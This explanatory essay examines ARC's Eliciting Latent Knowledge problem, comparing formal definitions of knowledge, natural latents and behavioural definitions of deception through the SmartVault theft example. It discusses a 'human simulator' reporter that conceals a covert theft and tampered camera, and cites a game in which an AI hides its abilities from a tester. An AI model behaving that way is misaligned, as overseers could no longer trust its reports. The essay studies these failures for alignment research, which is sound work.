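ARC worked through one example in enough detail to write code for it. It is set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change according to fixed rules. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. They explain the changing counts by supposing that certain kinds of objects exist, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally. The predictor tracks each cell.

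To find how likely an object is to be at a given place and time, the direct translator looks up the pattern of cells that makes up the object and adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which that pattern appears there at that time. The human simulator reduces each history to block counts and works out what a person would infer from those counts. An author could write both programs in Lean and prove that they differ.

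This works because somebody has already decided which pattern of cells goes with which object. The people in the example also use a catch-all word, "active", for anything that grows and shrinks at random, but it is much less obvious which patterns should count as active. Christiano and colleagues cannot say precisely what the translating functions should do in general, or even why to expect them to exist. Their intuition is that both nets predict well because both correspond to reality, so a translator should go from the predictor's net to reality and from there to the person's net. In a theorem, however, "reality" would also have to be a mathematical object, and whoever writes the theorem would have to describe that object in somebody's concepts.

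Mathematicians call a function well defined if its definition gives exactly one value for each input. When the predictor's concepts do not match the person's, there may be no such value or more than one.

- Suppose the toy predictor tracks only whether the picture will show a diamond. It is then in the same state for a safe diamond as for a covert theft, and no function of that state gives D. This does no harm if K can return "the predictor does not know", but the author has to provide for it.
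- Suppose instead that the predictor tracks single atoms, and that a thief swaps the diamond's atoms for new ones over many years. One function might count the diamond as present until half the original atoms are gone, and another until the last one is. They agree in every ordinary case, and nothing in either net favours one over the other.

Christiano and colleagues worry much less about a predictor that models atoms than about one whose concepts are neither finer nor coarser than human ones, and which people might not recognise as concepts at all. They also discuss letting people adopt whichever Bayes net predicts best. That net might have no variable for the diamond, or it might keep a variable with that name but use it for something else, which they consider worse if nobody notices. A formal proof would not reveal this, because the kernel's checks do not depend on what a variable's name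 means.

A formal definition of translation can also pick the wrong reporter. *Ontological crises in artificial agents' value systems*, the earliest paper on ontology mismatch that Christiano and colleagues know of, proposes matching states of the two models that behave alike. Matched states should look the same and lead to states that also match. In the toy vault, a covert theft looks like a safe diamond while the tampering lasts, so its best match in the person's model is the state in which the diamond is safe. The resulting translation is the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues make the same objection in general terms.

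### Asking only narrow questions

ARC responds to mismatch by requiring less of the reporter. Narrow elicitation covers questions that already mean something to the person, in situations where the right answer would be clear to anyone who understood what was going on. This includes a quick swap of the diamond for a fake, but not the diamond whose atoms change over the years.

Christiano and colleagues mainly want to know why things look normal. The ordinary explanation is that the diamond was there yesterday, nothing has happened to it since, and the camera works. Many other explanations are possible, such as a camera pointed at a moving picture or data that never came from the camera. In all of these, the scene looks normal only because someone deliberately made it look that way. The reporter has to tell the ordinary explanation from the rest, but doesn't have to describe the rest in detail.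 If the true cause is beyond human understanding, ARC would accept "it happened by chance" as an answer.

This helps with some questions that look hopeless at first. Imagine an AI system that describes the world as constantly changing physical fields, in which nothing like a chair persists. If someone asks it whether this is the chair she sat on a minute ago, it should answer yes, because "the same chair" is part of her explanation of why the chair looks the same. If somebody quickly replaces the chair piece by piece, it is debatable whether it is still the same chair, but the system would be plainly wrong to answer that nothing has happened to it.

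ARC applies the same idea to mistaken concepts. People who think that miasma causes flu will blame miasma when ten guests fall ill after a party. If a virus made them ill, the reporter should agree that there was miasma, because something real is producing the pattern people call miasma, but if someone poisoned the guests one by one, the reporter should disagree. The idea seems to be that a human concept translates into whatever fills that concept's role in the human explanation. This is probably the report's most promising hint about what K should be, though it is far from a definition. ARC would not accept a case about miasma as a counterexample to a strategy, because the concept is too poor to give clear answers.

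The toy vault is an easy case for narrow elicitation because the question about the diamond is narrow and "yes" is clearly wrong in the covert theft. A question about causes works even better because it can also reveal camera tampering when the diamond is still there. In that case, both reporters correctly answer that the diamond is present, but if the owner asks whether the picture shows a diamond because there is one in front of the camera, an honest reporter has to answer no.

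Using this in a theorem would require a formal test of whether a question is narrow. The test would have to consider the question and the situation together, since "Is the diamond present?" is clear in most situations and unclear in a few. It would also have to specify what someone who fully understood the situation would find clear, and nobody has a formal model of such a person. A test that is too strict would make the theorem empty again, while one that is too loose would include questions with no right answer. Christiano and colleagues could leave the matter open because they judged each counterexample as it came up, but a theorem has to cover all situations at once.

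ARC thinks there is a good chance that narrow answers are enough to keep people safe. If AI systems can keep people unharmed and give them time to become wiser, people can leave the harder questions to their future selves. But a theorem about narrow questions would not cover subtle manipulation. In ARC's example, someone watches a ten-second advertisement and, five years later, decides to devote her life to making paperclips. ARC has only a tentative idea for such cases. The reporter would help her compare many possible futures that look equally good to her beforehand. She could learn from it that in most of them she does not care about paperclips, and the reporter would not have to recognise the manipulation.

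### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when one agent's concepts can be translated into another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same world. They make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is. In ELK, Alice would be the person and Bob the predictor.

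Two conditions matter.

- **Mediation.** Once the latent L is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) · P(X₂ | L).
- **Redundancy.** Either observable is enough to work out the latent, so L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A latent that meets both conditions is natural. For example, the temperature of a gas at equilibrium is roughly natural over two well-separated chunks of it. Anyone can measure the temperature in either chunk, and given the temperature, the motion of the molecules in one chunk gives no information about the other.

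The theorem assumes that both agents' latents satisfy mediation. Alice can then be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural. If her latent is natural, she can work it out from either X₁ or X₂, so it is information the two observables share. Any information they share has to go through Bob's latent, so Bob's latent must contain hers.

For the other direction, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. By the same argument, it must also be a function of X₂, which gives redundancy.

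The result also holds approximately, with errors measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If Bob's latent falls short of mediation by a bits, and each observable leaves at most b bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most a + 2b bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin with an unknown bias, flipped 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether the first had more heads or tails, so the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

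A worst-case theorem requires this kind of statement. It covers every latent Bob could have, however strange, as long as the latent explains the connection between the observables. It is also a precise statement in probability theory, so an author could formalise it in Lean.

Testing the conditions on the toy vault requires a second camera, because they involve two observables. Suppose that a thief who tampers with one camera always tampers with the other, so the two pictures always agree. "The diamond is present" is a natural latent if nobody ever tampers, but not if tampering is possible, because a picture of a diamond then does not establish that the diamond is there. The natural latent is instead "the cameras show a diamond", which follows from either picture and fully explains why they agree. So the concept guaranteed to translate is the one the human simulator reports.

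Allowing for small errors does not help. Suppose that the diamond is safe in 899 of 1,000 episodes, openly stolen in 100 and covertly stolen in 1. "The diamond is present" is very nearly natural, since each picture leaves about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about it and its mediation error is about 0.008 bits. The theorem guarantees that any latent that fully explains the pictures leaves at most about 0.023 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is present. But a latent that records only what the cameras show meets this limit while being wrong about every covert theft, because the error is averaged over all episodes and covert thefts are too rare to affect it much.

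The left and right halves of the diamond would be better observables, because "the diamond is present" is natural over them if thieves never take just one half. A predictor that models both halves must then contain the concept. However, the theorem assumes that the person and the predictor make the same predictions about the observables, and the predictor outputs only footage. Someone would have to read its predictions about the halves out of its computation, which is the original problem.

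A person and the predictor may disagree even about what the footage will show. In one of ARC's examples, a plan repeatedly accesses one memory location, which can corrupt the camera's software. The predictor assigns a 50% chance that the diamond will look safe, while a person who does not understand why the plan does this assigns 2%. She could adopt the predictor's forecast, but her own concepts would then no longer explain what she expects to see.

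Wentworth and Lorell do not claim to have solved ELK, and they acknowledge their theorem's limits. Natural latents do not always exist, and where they do, people still have to find out which words refer to which latents. Their theorem guarantees only that a translating function exists, whereas the candidate theorem needs a training method that finds the function with reasonable resources.

### Defining deception by behaviour

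It might be easier to define dishonesty in terms of behaviour than to define honesty. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses definitions from earlier work by Ward and others. They are set in a structural causal game, a diagram whose arrows show which variables affect which others. Some variables are agents' decisions, and others are their payoffs.

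- An agent **believes** a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that it is false.
- An agent **intends** an outcome, roughly, if it would no longer mind choosing some other policy once the outcome was guaranteed anyway.
- One agent **deceives** another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the proposition, and the deceiver does not believe it.

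Their first example is a war game. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its own strength and chooses to defend or retreat. The target sees only this move and wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points if the target does not attack, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

A weak signaller gets 1 point if it retreats, because the target attacks. It gets 2 if it defends, because the target then believes it is strong, so it defends. If the target were certain not to attack, the weak signaller would retreat and get 3, so by defending it intends to prevent the attack. By the definition, it deceives the target.

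Because the definitions refer only to what agents do and would do, a program can apply them by checking every possible setting of the game. Sahbane and colleagues built such a check into training, and in both of their small games the agent learned the best non-deceptive policy. They warn that checking every setting may be infeasible in realistic problems. The definitions are precise enough to formalise, and a proof would not have to check the settings one by one.

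In the toy vault, the human simulator would be the deceiver and the owner its victim. During the covert theft, the simulator answers that the diamond is present, and the owner approves the plan. She has a false belief, since she would have rejected the plan if she had seen the empty pedestal. The simulator does not count as believing that the diamond is present, because its answer depends only on the picture and would be the same whether or not the diamond was there.

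But the reporter does not intend her approval. Suppose its goal is the one it was trained on, matching the answers people give. Even if her approval were guaranteed, an honest "no" would still fail to match those answers, so the reporter would have no reason to switch to it. By these definitions, the human simulator gives a false answer without deceiving anyone. An AI system could therefore prove that its training method never produces a deceptive reporter, even though the method could still produce the human simulator.

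The definitions might work better for the part of the vault that chooses plans. It picks plans for their ratings, and if the approval were guaranteed, another plan would do just as well. So it intends the approval and could count as deceptive. This would be worth knowing, but it would not answer the questions ELK is about. Christiano and colleagues chose questions about the outside world, such as where the diamond is, to avoid having to settle what the AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying".

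Under the definition of belief, the signaller in the war game has no belief about its own strength, even though it has observed it. The signaller defends whether it is strong or weak, so nothing it does depends on its strength. This is a serious gap for ELK, because the knowledge people most want to elicit may make no difference to what the model does.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give a fuller definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. This definition again depends on whether another action would be just as good if it were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance money intends to get the money. He does not intend to destroy the neighbour's car, even if he knows the fire will reach it, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

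In Ward and colleagues' main definition of intention, the diagram represents the world as the agent believes it to be. In an example they take from philosophy, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend to kill the pedestrian, because in his model of the world the pedestrian and his uncle are two people. Applying this definition to a predictor would require the predictor's own diagram. If that diagram has no variable for the diamond or for what the owner believes, the definition cannot be applied. Ward and colleagues also give a version that depends only on behaviour, and they prove that the two versions agree if the agent's choices are optimal across a range of changed circumstances.

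*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) comes closer to the problem of different ontologies. Earlier work on such games assumed that all the agents share one correct picture of the world and of each other's beliefs. In this paper, each agent can have its own diagram and beliefs about the other agents' diagrams.

In their example, a person who can already see an AI system's abilities is testing whether the system reports them truthfully. The system mistakenly believes that she cannot see them and that she is looking for dangerous capabilities. It therefore hides its abilities when they are high, and she does not deploy it. The two diagrams differ in what the person can see and what she wants, but the example needs no translation because the people who wrote them used the same variables in both, including one for the system's abilities. In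 the SmartVault, training produces the predictor's diagram, and nothing in it is labelled "diamond".

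## Defining what a model knows

The candidate theorem needs a function K that returns the answer the predictor knows to be right. Logicians, cryptographers and machine-learning researchers have all defined knowledge formally, mostly for other purposes, and an author could try any of their definitions as K. If a definition attributes too much knowledge to the predictor, the theorem is false, because no reporter can report it all with a feasible amount of compute. A definition that attributes too little lets a reporter hide the theft and still count as honest.

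Three cases from the vault help to compare the definitions.

- **The encrypted message.** The vault's sensors pick up a radio message between two thieves. The thieves use public-key encryption, which lets anyone scramble a message but requires a secret key to unscramble it. The predictor's state includes the scrambled message but not the key. Does the predictor know the content of the message?
- **The long search.** The predictor's state includes the building's floor plan and the guards' timetable. Together they settle whether a thief could reach the diamond unseen, but working this out would take a million times as much computation as predicting the footage, and the predictor doesn't do it. Does it know whether a thief could get in?
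- **The deceived owner.** A thief has taken the diamond and tampered with the camera. The predictor represents the theft. It also represents the owner's belief that the diamond is safe, because it has to predict what she will do when she walks into view. Does it know that the diamond is gone, and does the definition keep this apart from what the owner believes?

The answers that suit ELK are no, no and yes. The second is no even though the predictor has all the facts it needs. If a definition counted the result of the search as known, the reporter would have to run the search, and ARC's limit on extra computation rules that out.

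| The predictor knows something if ... | Encrypted message | Long search | Deceived owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| it is true in every situation compatible with the predictor's state | Known | Known | Kept apart |
| the predictor's own algorithm answers "yes" | Not known | Not known | Kept apart if the algorithm is sound |
| an efficient program with access to the predictor can output it | Not known | Depends on what counts as efficient | Kept apart if a formal rule fixes the right answers |
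| a probe of limited power can read it from the predictor's activations | Not known | Depends on the limit | Not reliably |
| it drives the predictor's behaviour as a belief would | Not known | Not known | Depends on what "as a belief would" means |

### Truth in every possible situation

The oldest of these definitions comes from epistemic logic, the branch of logic that studies knowledge and belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* explains that an agent knows a statement if the statement is true in every world the agent considers possible given its current information.

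Halpern, Moses and Vardi (1994), in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, give the version that computer scientists use for machines. They describe a system by listing all the ways it could run. At every moment of every run, the machine is in some local state, which holds all its information. Writing s(p) for the machine's local state at the point p:

> The machine knows φ at p if φ is true at every point p′ with s(p′) = s(p).

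For example, if the owner of the toy vault sees an empty pedestal, only one of the four cases fits, so she knows that the diamond is gone and that nobody has tampered with the camera. If she sees a diamond, the other three cases all fit. The diamond is missing in one of them, so she doesn't know that it is there.

The definition applies to any machine that has states, whatever goes on inside it, and has proved useful for analysing networks of computers that exchange messages. It also handles the deceived owner correctly, because "the diamond is gone" and "the owner thinks the diamond is safe" are separate statements, each true or false in every situation.

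Such a machine knows far too much by this definition. If φ is true in all the situations that fit its state, so is everything that follows from φ. The machine therefore knows every logical consequence of what it knows, along with every theorem of mathematics. Logicians call this logical omniscience. A scrambled message has only one possible content, so the predictor knows the content. The floor plan and timetable determine whether a thief could get in, so the predictor knows that too.

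The definition also ignores what the predictor computes, which is an even worse problem for ELK. The planned actions are part of the predictor's state, and in the toy vault they determine what happens to the diamond. Under this definition, a network with random weights would therefore count as knowing about the theft as soon as it received the list of actions, and so would a hard drive that stored the list.

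An author could try to fix this by changing which runs the system includes. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, found that the properties of this kind of knowledge depend crucially on such assumptions. If the author adds runs in which the same actions have different effects, the hard drive no longer knows about the theft, but a well-trained predictor that receives the same list no longer knows about it either.

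Other repairs deal with one difficulty at a time. *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis* describes an approach that treats messages as indistinguishable to a machine that lacks their keys. This gives the right answer for the encrypted message, but it doesn't capture limits on computation in general, so the result of the long search would still count as known. Philosophers have tried broader repairs. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, examines three well-known ones and concludes that two fail. He thinks the third can escape some of its problems, but only by becoming a theory in which knowledge is a relation to sentences, which its supporters wanted to avoid.

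Even the definition's success with the deceived owner depends on assuming a table that gives the truth of every statement in every situation. Ontology mismatch would make it difficult to write such a table for "the diamond is present".

### Having an algorithm for the answer

Halpern, Moses and Vardi developed their own definition because machines often have to act on what they know, and a machine can act only on what it can work out. They divide the local state into an algorithm A and the remaining data d. Given a statement and the data, the algorithm returns "Yes", "No" or "?".

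> The machine has algorithmic knowledge of φ if A(φ, d) = "Yes".

"No" means that the machine does not know φ, not that φ is false. "?" means that the machine can't tell whether it knows φ. In the card game blackjack, for example, an expert and a novice may see the same cards, but the expert knows more about what to do next because she has a better algorithm.

The definition requires the algorithm to be part of the machine's state, because a suitable algorithm always exists. For any yes-or-no question, either a program that always answers "Yes" or one that always answers "No" is right. A machine that could run both programs wouldn't know which one to trust, so nobody would credit it with knowing the answer.

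This definition gives the intended result for the encrypted message, which is close to one of their own examples. Of two people with the same scrambled text, only the one with the secret key knows what it says, because only that person can unscramble it efficiently. The long search doesn't count as knowledge either, because the predictor never runs it.

By itself, this definition describes belief rather than knowledge, because the algorithm can answer "Yes" wrongly. Halpern and colleagues call an algorithm sound if its "Yes" and "No" answers are always correct by the possible-situations definition. An algorithm that gave the deceived owner's answers would not be sound, because it would wrongly answer "Yes" to "the diamond is safe".

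The definition fails when someone tries to find the algorithm A in a predictor, because the predictor doesn't take questions as input. Only the reporter does. If the reporter is A, the predictor counts as knowing whatever the reporter answers, so every reporter is honest, including the human simulator.

Requiring the reporter to be sound rules out the human simulator but still allows a reporter that answers "?" to everything. To exclude that reporter, the author must also require completeness, meaning that the algorithm always gives a definite answer. Halpern and colleagues allow this requirement to cover only certain statements and data, much as the candidate theorem covers only the questions in Q and the situations in S. But wherever an algorithm is both sound and complete, algorithmic knowledge is the same as possible-situations knowledge, so the reporter would have to unscramble the thieves'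 message.

A definition could instead require that some fast algorithm compute the answer across a whole range of cases, which avoids the trick with the two constant programs. *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis* attributes an early version of this idea to Moses. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) also treats much everyday knowledge as having an internal method that can answer many questions in reasonable time, but points out how omniscience could return. If someone can compute two quantities efficiently, a natural rule says that she can also compute their sum efficiently. But applying such rules without limit would imply that she can compute anything efficiently. To avoid this, a definition has to keep a running total of the computation used.

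### What an efficient program could extract

Cryptographers needed a definition of knowledge for cases where someone wants to prove that she knows a secret without revealing it, such as when she logs in to a computer. Her program, the prover, exchanges messages with a checking program, the verifier, which accepts or rejects. Cryptographers had to specify what the verifier's acceptance shows about the prover.

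*On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (Bellare and Goldreich, 1992) defines knowledge using a separate program, the extractor. The prover knows the secret if an extractor that can run the prover in any way can output the secret in a reasonable time.

One of their examples uses graphs, which are sets of dots joined by lines. Two public graphs, G₁ and G₂, have the same structure but different labels on their dots. The secret is the relabelling that turns G₁ into G₂, which may be hard to find when the graphs are large.

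1. The prover relabels G₁ at random and sends the result, H.
2. The verifier picks G₁ or G₂ at random and asks how it matches H.
3. The prover sends a relabelling, and the verifier accepts if it works.

A prover with the secret can always answer, but one without it can prepare for only one of the two questions, for example by making H from G₂, and will pass half the time.

To get the secret, the extractor runs the prover until it has sent H, asks about G₁, then rewinds the prover to the same point and asks about G₂. If it gets both answers, it combines them into the secret, a relabelling that turns G₁ into H and then H into G₂. The prover only needs to be able to answer both questions about the same H, and need not have the secret written anywhere in its memory.

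Real provers may succeed only some of the time, so the definition connects the prover's success rate with the time allowed for extraction. If p is the probability that the verifier accepts, κ is the probability that it might accept a prover without the secret (here 1/2), and n is the length of the public input, then

> expected steps for the extractor ≤ nᶜ / (p − κ), whenever p > κ,

where c is a constant. For a prover that always passes, the divisor is 0.5. For one that passes 51% of the time, it is 0.01, so the extractor may take 50 times as long. A single extractor must work for every prover, however the prover works and however much computing power it has.

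Bellare and Goldreich's definition is very close to what ELK requires. A reporter is a kind of extractor, and the training method T in the candidate theorem has to work for every predictor in its class. The definition would need some adjustment, because a reporter can look at the predictor's activations (the numbers it computes along the way), while Bellare and Goldreich's extractor only exchanges messages with the prover. With that change, the definition handles the encrypted message correctly. If the encryption is secure, no efficient program can get the content from the predictor's state, so the predictor doesn't count as knowing it.

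The long search is a less clear case. Cryptographers usually call a program efficient if its running time is at most some fixed power of the length of its input, so a program that takes a million times longer still counts as efficient. A theorem about a real vault would need to limit the actual number of operations. The extractor also doesn't have to get the answer from the prover, so if the secret is easy to compute from the public graphs, every prover that convinces the verifier counts as knowing it. Likewise, an extractor with enough computing power could simulate the building from the list of actions and discover the theft without using anything the predictor had learned.

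The definition also needs a formal relation that specifies which outputs are correct. The relation for the graphs is simple: an output is correct if it turns G₁ into G₂. With a similar relation for the diamond, the definition would cover the case in which the owner is deceived. Without one, it can't distinguish a program that extracts the owner's belief from one that extracts the truth. Bellare and Goldreich also limit the definition to knowledge that the prover demonstrates in the exchange, which they distinguish from everything the prover knows. ELK is mostly about knowledge that a model has had no occasion to demonstrate.

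### What a limited probe can read

Researchers usually look for knowledge in a neural network with a probe, a small separate model trained to read some property from the network's activations. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) turned this into a formal definition of knowledge because they could find no well-defined one for language models.

One definition measures a model's knowledge of a question using a method that scores possible answers. Every correct answer is paired with every plausible wrong one, and knowledge is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. If there are two correct phrasings and three wrong answers, there are six pairs, and a method that ranks five of them correctly gives a knowledge of 5/6. Perfect knowledge is 1. The result depends on the scoring method. An external method uses only the probabilities the model gives to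 words, while an internal one can also use its activations.

They tested three models with about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or whom somebody married. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and had another language model mark them. Their internal method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The probe found more knowledge than any external method in all three models, by 40% on average, although the gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. (The researchers had added it to the list themselves.)

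These results support the idea behind ELK that a model's activations can contain information missing from its answers. But the claim that the models knew those answers depends on whether anything a linear probe can read from the activations counts as knowledge.

If probes could compute any function, rather than only linear ones, the predictor would count as knowing everything it knows under the possible-situations definition, including the content of the encrypted message. This is because whenever the predictor's state fixes a fact, some function takes the state and returns the fact.

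A linear probe may instead be too weak. Suppose a network stores a fact in a simple encrypted form, as two bits. The first is a random key. The second equals the fact if the key is 0 and the opposite of the fact if the key is 1. If all four combinations are equally common, a linear probe that compares a weighted sum of the bits with a threshold can get at most three of them right. A probe with one more layer can get all four right. So whether the network counts as knowing the fact depends on which of these two simple probes the author chose.

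A stronger probe might also score well by fitting its own training data instead of reading what the network represents. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of methods for explaining AI systems, describes this worry and notes that researchers have not settled on how to design probes. For ELK, an author could take the theorem's own limit on computation and count something as known if a probe within that limit can read it. This would give a principled reason to exclude the long search. But the limit would probably still allow a human simulator, since ARC worries that simulating a person may take less computation than translating.

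The deceived owner is the hardest case for probes, because somebody has to label the probe's training data. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out that researchers can label only settled facts. Among these, being true coincides with many other properties, such as being true and believed by most Westerners, and a probe might have learned any of them. In earlier work, they examined a probe that identified true statements with over 80% accuracy. Its training data included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations like "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negations, accuracy dropped to between 40% and 60%, even if the probe had trained on some of them.

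A model may nonetheless keep truth and opinion apart internally. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a probe for which false statements people of a past era believed is nearly perpendicular to the probe for truth. This is encouraging, but training the belief probe required examples of what people of that era did and did not believe, and in the vault case nobody has examples of thefts that fool everyone.

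### What drives the model's behaviour

A model may contain information without using it, and many philosophers would hesitate to call such information a belief. There are standard ways to find out what people act on, such as offering someone a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows to learn which she thinks is more likely. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein note that this doesn't work with a language model, which can't receive the dollar and may not care about it. Researchers can, however, look inside the model and change what they find there. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for an internal representation to count as a belief.

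- Accuracy: it is mostly right about matters on which the model ought to be right.
- Coherence: it treats a statement and its rephrasings alike, fits together logically, and extends to combinations such as "A and B".
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works for different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it, as it would on a belief, to decide what to output.

All four criteria can be met to different degrees. Accuracy and coherence together are not enough, since a representation of "most Westerners believe this" can meet both fairly well. Uniformity is partly for the convenience of researchers, who could not do much with a representation they had to look for in a different place for every sentence.

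The use criterion excludes information that only a probe reads. Researchers test for use by changing a representation and checking whether the output changes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If the model switches from the umbrella to the newspaper after someone shifts its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", it was probably relying on that representation. The encrypted message fails this test because changing its content would not change the prediction. The result of the long search also fails, because the predictor never computes it.

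Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, use this kind of test on a case much like the deceived owner. They give a model a text such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Capable models answer "blue" if asked about Anna and "red" if asked about the cup. They look for a small part of the model's internal state that controls the answer. They copy that part from the model's processing of one text into its processing of another, then check whether the answer changes to match the first text.

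Steele and colleagues found one part of the model that holds the colour and another, where the question comes, that selects whose colour the model reads out. The part that holds the colour has no label for belief or reality. When they trained a swap to change the answer about Anna's belief, the same swap changed the answer about reality with 89–95% of its original effect, in models from three families. They assume that information counts if changing it changes the answers, but take no position on whether it amounts to belief.

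This is a problem for anyone who relies on use alone. A researcher who found only the part that holds the colour could show that it controls the model's answers without knowing whether it held the truth or Anna's belief. The experiment was also easier than the vault in one respect, because the text stated what was real, whereas the predictor has to work that out.

Herrmann and Levinstein ask that a model use a representation in "a role appropriate for belief", a requirement meant to deal with such cases. They admit that nobody yet has a comprehensive test for it. The test is simple for grammar. If someone edits a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should continue with "is" instead of "are". For beliefs, the expected change depends on what the model is trying to do. An honest model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs, but they use them to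 produce opposite answers. In the example of the deceived owner, the predictor uses both the theft and the owner's belief to predict the footage, so a formal definition would have to specify which of the two plays the role of the predictor's own belief.

Definitions by use can also miss knowledge in the toy vault. In the covert theft, tampering alone is enough to make the footage show a diamond, so changing the predictor's value for the diamond from "absent" to "present" would not change the footage it predicts. By a definition that tests for use in each case separately, the predictor therefore does not know that the diamond is gone.

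One sign of knowledge on ARC's informal list has the same gap. Christiano and colleagues look for a case in which the model's output scores better than it would if the other answer were true. In the covert theft, the predicted footage is equally accurate whether or not the diamond is there. Questions about tampering don't have this problem because, without tampering, the camera would have shown an empty pedestal and the prediction would have been wrong.

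The definition could instead test for use across all cases, since the diamond affects the picture when nobody touches the camera. But training a predictor only on footage doesn't reward it for tracking the diamond once the camera no longer shows it. A variable that was reliable in every ordinary case might be meaningless in the covert theft and still count as what the predictor knows.

Another approach defines belief by a model's outputs alone. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infer a single number from a model's answers, interpret it as a degree of belief, and check whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. They found that it predicted the responses of more capable models better. This is a reasonable test of whether "belief" is a useful word for describing a model. It would help less with ELK, where the worry is that two models could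 give the same answers to every question people can check and different answers to the rest.

### Whether "knows" needs a definition

Some researchers think an adequate definition can be found. Herrmann and Levinstein expect methods for reading models to improve, and they hope to find representations that meet all four of their criteria well enough. They reject the argument that a language model can't know anything because all it does is predict text. Training rewards predicting text, but tracking the truth may be a good way to do that, just as evolution rewarded reproduction and still produced people who are often right about their surroundings. They accept that there may be no representation in a language model that meets the criteria, and they think talk of its beliefs would then be much less useful.

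Cryptography offers some support for this optimism. "Knowing a secret" once seemed as vague as "knowing where the diamond is", and cryptographers now prove theorems about it. But defining it correctly took them more than one attempt. Bellare and Goldreich wrote their paper because the commonly cited definitions required nothing of the extractor when a prover succeeded too rarely. Researchers had wrongly assumed that all such provers could be ignored. A prover can succeed often enough to matter for some inputs and still fall below the level at which the definitions applied. People had used these definitions to argue that an encryption scheme was secure. It was, but experts had overlooked a gap in the argument.

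Others regard "knows" as a loose everyday word that a solution should avoid. People use it for a name on the tip of the tongue, a proof they could reconstruct in an afternoon, and a fact they would act on but never put into words. Halpern and colleagues used more than one definition, keeping the possible-situations definition for analysing a system from outside and adding algorithmic knowledge for machines that have to act. On this view, the theorem should state directly what the owner needs, and it is a mistake to ask which definition captures what a predictor really knows. ARC has since moved in this direction, asking whether a model produced its output for the usual reason.

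In 2021, Christiano and colleagues left the meaning of "know" to human judgement for the time being. They thought a proposal would already be significant progress if it was good enough to make people argue about what the model really knew. This is sensible for researchers looking for ideas, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide whether to accept a machine-checked proof.

For that person, the definition has to cover the cases in which the predictor has detected something dangerous, without requiring a reporter to break codes or run endless searches. It doesn't have to match everything people mean by "knows". Something between algorithmic knowledge and a probe with a fixed budget might work for the encrypted message and the long search. The deceived owner is a harder case, because the definitions that handle it rely on the author to supply the truth from outside, and those based only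 on the predictor don't reliably distinguish its representation of the diamond from its representation of what she thinks. Avoiding the word "knows" doesn't solve this, since any replacement would still have to distinguish a real picture of a diamond from a faked one.

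## ARC's alternative: heuristic arguments in place of proofs

Since 2022, ARC has looked for a way to explain why a model produces its usual output and then test whether the same explanation holds in a new case. This work has largely replaced its attempts to say what a predictor knows. The explanations would be heuristic arguments rather than proofs, because ARC doubts that anyone can prove much about a large neural network. Proofs are already difficult for a very small network.

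### Proofs about a very small network

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out to prove that some small networks are good at picking the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. ARC funded the project. Each network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with only one layer. The team trained 151 of them, which gave the right answer 99.92% of the time on average.

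They first worked out how the networks do this. A transformer gives each item in its input a certain amount of attention, and these networks give each number about 3.4 times as much as they would give the number one below it. The largest number therefore usually gets most of the attention, almost regardless of the order of the numbers, and the network copies it to the output.

Each proof consists of a mathematical argument and a computation. The argument proves that a certain program never overstates the accuracy of any network of this design, and the computation runs that program on one network. The argument is short, so the number of arithmetic operations in the run is a good measure of the proof's length.

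| What the proof does | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the network on every possible input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Checks only simplified inputs | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also bounds parts of the network separately | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for combining the parts | about 2 million | 34.9% |
| Nothing | 0 | 0% |

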